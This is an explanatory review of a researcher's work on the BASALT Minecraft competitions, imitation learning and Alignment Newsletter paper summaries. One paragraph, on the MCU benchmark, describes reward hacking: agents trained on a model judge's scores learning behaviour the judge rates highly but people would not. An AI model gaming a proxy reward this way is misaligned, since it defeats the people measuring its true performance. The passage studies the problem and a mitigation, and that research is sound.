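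They also accept that a second round of judging might reorder the top three, which seems likely because first and third place are only 0.12 apart. If each task score has an independent error of about 0.7, the average of four could be off by up to about 0.35. The gap between NotYourRL and fourth-placed mina is much larger, at 0.50. The scores depend on which agents are in the group, so they cannot be used to tell whether agents improved from one year to the next.

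### Pretraining or image augmentation?

Pretraining a network on images before imitation learning could reduce the number of costly demonstrations it needs. Chen, Toyer and colleagues (2022) tested this idea at CHAI in *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*. Wild is the third author and shares equal credit with Xin Chen and Sam Toyer.

The researchers compared five ways of training an encoder, the part of the network that summarises an image. One method reconstructs the image from its summary, another predicts the next image from the current image and action, and a third predicts which action came between two images. The other two, SimCLR and temporal CPC, are contrastive, meaning they train the encoder to give matching images similar summaries and unrelated images different ones. SimCLR matches altered copies of one image, while temporal CPC matches images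 from successive moments.

The tests covered ten tasks from three sets of simulated environments. The team used each method either before behavioural cloning or alongside it, and also tried pretraining with GAIL. They mainly compared these approaches with behavioural cloning plus image augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, for example by shifting or rotating them. Without this comparison, a researcher might credit pretraining with a gain that much simpler image changes could also produce.

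Pretraining did not consistently beat augmentation. On a task in which a simulated arm reaches for a target, plain behavioural cloning scored 452 and adding augmentation raised the score to 874. The five pretrained versions, which also used augmentation, scored between 774 and 907. On unseen levels of the game Fruitbot, augmentation raised the score from 2.2 to 13.7. One pretrained version scored 15.6, but another scored −3. Training the encoder alongside the policy gave small gains in one set of environments and none overall in the other two. Chen and colleagues did not correct their significance tests for the large number of comparisons. This made chance improvements more likely to appear significant, which strengthens the evidence that pretraining had no consistent benefit.

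Augmentation sometimes reduced performance. On a task that involves spinning an object with a simulated finger, it lowered the score from 940 to 730. The correct action there depends on the finger's angle, and rotating the image obscures that angle.

Chen and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps less here than in image classification because the correct action often depends on small details. A picture of a plane differs from a picture of a deer in many obvious ways, whereas a turn of a few degrees can change whether the agent should go left or right. In the platform game CoinRun, the SimCLR encoder responded mainly to the shape of the background and less to obstacles and gold. Another encoder's summaries grouped images by how much reward the player could expect, but not by which action to take. Pretraining might therefore be more useful for learning reward functions than policies. The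 GAIL experiments offer little support for this, because pretraining the discriminator, which acts somewhat like a reward function, barely changed the results.

### BASALT 2022 and the evaluation dataset

The second competition, in 2022, used the same four tasks but let participants build on pretraining at a much larger scale by fine-tuning VPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to play Minecraft from online videos. In *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) report that all the agents could now find their way around the world, and that they differed mainly in how well they placed blocks and how coherently they acted. Wild was not an author of this retrospective.

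The number of teams rose from 37 to 63 and submissions from 271 to 504, helped by an introductory task with a reward function. Only 11 teams beat the baselines, up from 10, which Milani and colleagues take as a sign that most of the newcomers were less experienced. Judges called a draw in 27% to 44% of comparisons, depending on the task, down from 80% in 2021. This may be because the agents had become easier to tell apart, or because the organisers had replaced a small group of contractors with online workers who had to justify their answers.

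A partly scripted entry won again. The GoUp team trained image detectors to find caves, animals and flat ground, and wrote fixed sequences of actions for building pillars, walls and doors. It averaged 0.73, far ahead of the second-placed team's 0.13 but far behind the two human experts, who scored 2.17 and 2.43. KAIROS returned with a method that learned from live human comparisons and scored −0.36. KABasalt, which also set out to learn from comparisons, scored −0.38. Both finished slightly below the behavioural cloning baseline's −0.32, although the leaderboard was meant to encourage this kind of work. The organisers gave both teams separate research prizes for following the intent of the competition.

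In 2023 the organisers released the material as a lasting benchmark. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) provides 361 hours of demonstrations, or 26 million image-action pairs, and 3,049 human comparisons of 17 agents. Researchers can compare a new agent with recordings of these 17 without paying people to judge the old ones again. This helps because scores from separate contests are not comparable. People must still do the final judging, and agents may use only what appears on the screen.

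Judges also answered specific questions about each pair of videos, and their answers showed weaknesses that a pass-or-fail test would miss. GoUp's agent came closer than other programs to the human experts' rate of making waterfalls, but it did poorly at choosing a location and taking a good photograph. No algorithm outperformed the human players on any question.

### Minecraft benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

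Those 3,049 comparisons took people 273 hours, and most newer Minecraft benchmarks avoid this work by using tasks that a program can check. In *MineNPC-Task* (2026), players propose the tasks, but simple automatic tests determine whether an agent completes them. *MineExplorer* (2026) tests whether agents can discover unstated steps towards a goal, and measures progress with rule-based milestones. People check that the tasks are sound but do not judge the agents. *Mine Odyssey* (October 2026) lets agents write control routines and process map information, and records the places they visit. These benchmarks cover memory, exploration and navigation, which also matter for BASALT's tasks, but they do not measure whether a house suits its village.

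*MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023; current version 2025) is a benchmark that keeps open-ended tasks but replaces the human judge with a model. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, writes criteria for each task and then scores frames from a video of the agent's attempt. Its assessments agreed with human ratings 91.5% of the time, and in a trial on 30 samples it was about eight times as cost-effective as human judging. The leading agents had moderate success on simple tasks and did worse as conditions became harder. They were particularly weak at creativity and at recognising their own mistakes.

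An automatic judge brings back the problem that BASALT's designers wanted to avoid. Shah explained in his newsletter that any automated evaluation could serve as a reward function, and MCU's software lets researchers train agents on its scores. The 91.5% agreement might fall after such training, because an agent could learn behaviour that the model rates highly but a person would not. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, similarly defines reward hacking as what happens when a proxy reward that works over one range of behaviour makes the system worse at the true objective outside that range. He proposes training the agent to raise the proxy score while staying close to a reference policy's behaviour.

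## Newsletter summaries and machine learning explainers

Entrants in the BASALT competition had recordings of people to learn from and no reward function. In 2019, two years before the competition, Wild was reviewing research on this kind of learning for the Alignment Newsletter. Each review summarises a paper and usually ends with a signed opinion, which separates Wild's judgement from the researchers' claims.

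### The Alignment Newsletter

Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at CHAI, sent the first issue of the Alignment Newsletter on 9 April 2018 to himself and one test recipient. *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019) reported 889 subscribers. Shah estimated that only 100 to 200 of them could be researchers in AI safety and AI policy, and he was unsure who the rest were. His *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* reported 2,443 subscribers. The total had passed 2,600 by May 2022, according to the entry *Alignment Newsletter* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The latest episode of the audio version, the Alignment Newsletter Podcast, covers issue 173 and dates from July 2022.

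Shah called the opinions "probably the key feature" of the newsletter. Researchers write up ideas they think are important, so their papers tend to be positive about them, and a comment from someone who did not do the work helps readers judge how much a result matters. He also saw a risk that beliefs would spread just because they had appeared in the newsletter, since nearly everyone in the field read it, though he doubted this would happen with any single idea. Readers rarely argued back, and apart from one colleague, someone commented on the content about once every three or four weeks.

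Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks joined Shah within the first year and took over some of the summaries. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), the newsletter had eight active summarisers by September 2019, who could choose to be paid, and new ones applied through a formal process. Shah had considered writing all the opinions himself while other people wrote summaries, but Wild's items are marked "summarized by Cody" and have a "Cody's opinion" below the summary.

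Wild wrote ten items in issues 57, 58 and 65 of the 173 that Shah lists in *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), and nine of the items include an opinion. Five are about learning from recordings of people or other experts. The rest cover cooperation between agents, the practical difficulties of RL, the use of language in RL, and how neural networks train.

None of Wild's nine opinions directly addresses the risk of an AI catastrophe, which Shah often discussed. In issue 58, for example, Shah wrote that he was most worried about trained systems that pursue goals different from the one used to train them. Wild's opinions in the same issue are about whether a method would work outside a toy example and how an experiment might be improved. The newsletter filed five of Wild's ten items under "Other progress in AI", separately from alignment research. The summarisers may have divided the papers by expertise,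 so this pattern doesn't show that Wild thought the risk was small.

### Learning from people at play

Issue 65 opens with Wild's summary of *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (Lynch, Khansari and colleagues, 2019), in which people "played" with a robot by operating it remotely with no assigned task. Ordinary demonstrations take a lot of work because someone has to record a new set for every task. Random movements are easy to collect, but they will rarely get a robot to open a drawer. Play takes more effort than random movement but less than demonstrations, since nobody has to label the recordings or reset the scene. In the same amount of time, it covers about four times as many kinds of interaction as task demonstrations do.

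Wild introduces the paper through these two problems and then gives an example of what play might teach a robot, "how do I move this block inside a drawer". Only after that does Wild describe the networks. The method cuts the recordings into short windows and trains three networks together:

- The first sees everything the person did in a window and produces a probability distribution q over possible "plans". A plan, z, is a list of numbers that summarises a sequence of actions.
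- The second sees only how the window began and ended, and produces its own distribution p over plans.
- The third turns a plan into actions.

In simplified form, training minimises

−log π(actions | z) + β · KL(q ‖ p), with z drawn from q.

The first term is small when the third network reproduces what the person did. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) log[q(z)/p(z)], which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ. The number β sets the weight of this term. Matching the distributions matters because the finished robot has no recording to use. It receives only where things are and where they should be, so the second network has to produce a plan that the third can carry out. Wild explains this without a formula, by saying what each plan is for.

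Lynch and colleagues found that their system did better on a range of tasks than models trained on demonstrations of each task. Wild "really liked" the paper for how it combined ideas and for its practical answer to the cost of demonstrations. As Wild describes it, the comparison changed both the data and the method, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the plans. Wild's practical point has held up, as later robotics researchers also turned to play data because it is easy to collect in bulk.

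A few months earlier, in issue 57, *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety*, Wild had reviewed *Perceptual Values from Observation* by Ashley Edwards and a colleague. Their method would not suit play, as they assume that a recording of an expert ends when the expert reaches the goal and that moments closer to the end are more valuable. With a discount factor of 0.9, for instance, the last moment might be worth 1 and a moment three steps earlier 0.9³, or about 0.73. An agent can then learn which situations are good without seeing a reward.

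Wild liked how clear and easy to use this rule was, but worried about videos that do not fit its assumption about goals. Recordings of play are one example, because they end wherever the person happened to stop. Lynch and colleagues also use the end of each window as a goal, but only as a place the robot could learn to reach, so they do not need to assume that the person wanted to get there.

### Copying an expert who has two good options

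In issue 58, Wild summarised *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* by Liyiming Ke and colleagues. The paper examines how a policy should copy an expert when it cannot do so perfectly. f-divergences are a family of measures of the difference between two probability distributions, including the KL divergence. The value of the KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, and this order affects what the policy learns.

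Suppose an expert driver approaches a tree and swerves left 49% of the time and right 49% of the time, but makes a mistake and goes straight on the other 2%. Policy A spreads its choices around the middle, while policy B nearly always goes left:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Left / straight / right | 30% / 40% / 30% | 96% / 2% / 2% |
| KL(expert ‖ policy) | 0.42 | 1.24 |
| KL(policy ‖ expert) | 0.90 | 0.58 |

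Behavioural cloning minimises the first measure, which heavily penalises a policy for neglecting something the expert does. This measure favours A, which drives into the tree 40% of the time. The second measure heavily penalises a policy for doing things the expert rarely does, and it favours B. Ke and colleagues argue for the second because, in Wild's summary, an average of two safe choices may not be safe, and they build an imitation method around an approximation of that measure.

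That clause leaves out a condition. The choice between the two measures matters when the policy cannot represent both options, for example because it picks one steering angle and adds a little random variation. A network that can set the three probabilities freely could copy the expert exactly, and both measures would be zero. A reader of Wild's summary alone might think that behavioural cloning always steers towards the middle.

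In the opinion, Wild welcomed the link between two areas of research but suspected that the method would make it even harder for a policy to outperform its demonstrator. Policy B illustrates this concern because it drops one of the expert's habits without adding anything better. Wild added that this was really a criticism of imitation learning in general.

One way past the limit is to combine demonstrations with a reward, as in another paper Wild reviewed in issue 65, *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, by Caglar Gulcehre, Tom Le Paine and colleagues. Their system, R2D3, learns tasks in which an agent must do many things correctly before it gets any reward. It stores about 100 demonstrations separately from its own attempts and learns a Q-function, which estimates the future reward from each action. Within each set, it trains more often on the steps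 with the largest prediction error, r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a). This error is the difference between its old estimate for action a in situation s and a new one based on the reward r and the situation s′ that followed.

R2D3 reached human level on four of eight tasks, while the comparison systems almost never completed any of them. The tasks were too long for an agent to solve by chance and varied too much for pure imitation to work. Wild thought the technique was a fairly straightforward combination of existing ones and found the results "surprisingly impressive".

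Shah discussed both demonstration papers in the same issue, while commenting on an experiment in which agents playing hide-and-seek had used vast computing power to discover six successive strategies. He suggested that human play data or demonstrations might drastically reduce the computing power needed by showing agents useful behaviour they would otherwise have to find for themselves. The 2022 BASALT competition gives some support to this idea, since entrants could build on a model that had learned Minecraft from online videos, and all the agents could find their way around.

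### Does influence amount to cooperation?

Wild's item on *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep RL*, by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, drew more discussion from readers. Jaques and colleagues studied groups of agents that do better if they coordinate, and gave some agents an extra reward for influencing what others do. Even a few of these agents helped a group avoid coordination failures and raised its total reward. In one experiment, the extra reward applied only to the messages an agent sent.

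Wild explains influence as high mutual information between two agents' actions, so knowing one action tells you a lot about the other. Mutual information is the sum of p(a, b) log[p(a, b)/(p(a)p(b))] over all pairs of actions a and b, and it is zero when the actions are independent. This short definition of influence can mislead. If two cars always stop and go together at a traffic light that is red half the time, their actions share one bit of mutual information, the maximum for two possible actions, but neither car influences the other. Jaques and colleagues exclude such cases by asking how the second agent's choice would have changed if the first had acted differently in the same situation.

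Wild found it interesting that rewarding agents for influence rather than for helping could produce "apparently altruistic behavior". They also pointed out that the influencers were a separate group from the agents they influenced. The influencers might collect less of the ordinary reward because they were busy earning the extra one, which made their altruism rather artificial. Wild wanted to see a more symmetrical version.

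A reader replied that Jaques herself thought the effect on altruism probably depended on the environment. Another participant illustrated Wild's point about the two groups with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. If Alice accepts an offer of an extra $5 a round for always cooperating, Bob does best by always defecting.

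Excluding the bonus, the pair now earn $3 a round together, more than the $2 they would earn if both defected but less than the $4 if both cooperated. A group's total reward can therefore rise because a bonus has changed one agent's incentives, even if neither agent has learned to cooperate. This supports Wild's caution in writing "apparently". The objection applies less to the experiment with messages, because agents would learn to ignore messages that were useless to them, and a sender that everyone ignores earns no influence reward.

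### Explaining why training succeeds or fails

Four of Wild's items explain findings about machine learning itself. Two cover surveys. In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Gabriel Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list obstacles such as slow simulators and the need for safety, and propose a test system, a simulated humanoid with some of these difficulties built in. Wild, whose job was building experiments, recommended the paper as an introduction but wanted a fuller description of the test system.

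The other, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* by Jelena Luketina and colleagues, urged researchers to give RL agents the knowledge in language models trained on large amounts of text. Wild judged it mostly useful as a starting point for further reading. The survey's recommendation has held up well, and by 2025 researchers were using language models to write reward functions for adversarial policies and to score agents in Minecraft.

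*Ray Interference*, by Tom Schaul and colleagues, tries to explain why an RL agent often stops improving for a long time before getting better again. Wild names two conditions. First, a task contains several skills that share the same network weights, so an update that improves one can make another worse. Second, an agent learns a skill faster when it is already fairly good at that skill, partly because a bad agent rarely produces successful attempts to learn from.

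The second effect can be strong. Suppose an agent chooses the right action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), earns a reward of 1 for doing so, and adjusts its single weight θ in proportion to the slope of its expected reward. Its success rate then grows at a speed proportional to p²(1 − p)². This is 0.0625 at p = 0.5 and about 0.0001 at p = 0.01, so the agent improves more than 600 times more slowly at the lower success rate. If practice at one skill reduces the success rate at another to 1%, the second skill may take a very long time to recover.

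Wild called this a useful concept but doubted that much could be done about it. Unlike real tasks, the paper's toy example separates neatly into skills. The only remedy Wild saw was to prefer off-policy methods, which can learn from data other than the agent's current behaviour, such as its earlier attempts. This addresses the shortage of successful examples, especially if the data include demonstrations, as they do in R2D3, but it does not stop skills from interfering with one another in shared weights.

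A reader suggested that AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, might avoid the problem by training specialist agents on narrower goals. Another replied that the final agent would need every skill, so interference could still affect it.

Wild's most detailed discussion of deep learning in these issues is about *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* by Hattie Zhou, Janice Lan, Rosanne Liu and colleagues. The newsletter also links to a longer summary by Wild. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large network contains a much smaller one that could have learned the task nearly as well on its own from the same initial weights. To find it, researchers train the large network, remove the connections whose final weights are small, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and train again.

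Zhou and colleagues varied each step. Keeping the original signs of the remaining weights, positive or negative, mattered more than keeping their exact sizes. Freezing some of the removed weights at their starting values, instead of setting them all to zero, could also improve results. A network with random weights could even become surprisingly accurate without any training of those weights, if the researchers learned which ones to keep and set the rest to zero. This is possible because choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of training, and even 20 weights allow 2²⁰ selections, just over a million.

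Wild's summary confusingly uses "pruned weights" for both the weights that remain after pruning, which must keep their signs, and the weights that pruning removes, which are set to zero. A newcomer could easily conclude that the signs of the removed weights matter.

The paper offered no overall theory, and Wild defended that decision. Wild would have found a unified explanation exciting, but respected the researchers for running clean experiments "without trying to construct explanations just for the sake of having them". Wild and Anderson later ran a similar kind of test, forcing inactive units in a transformer to stay at zero.
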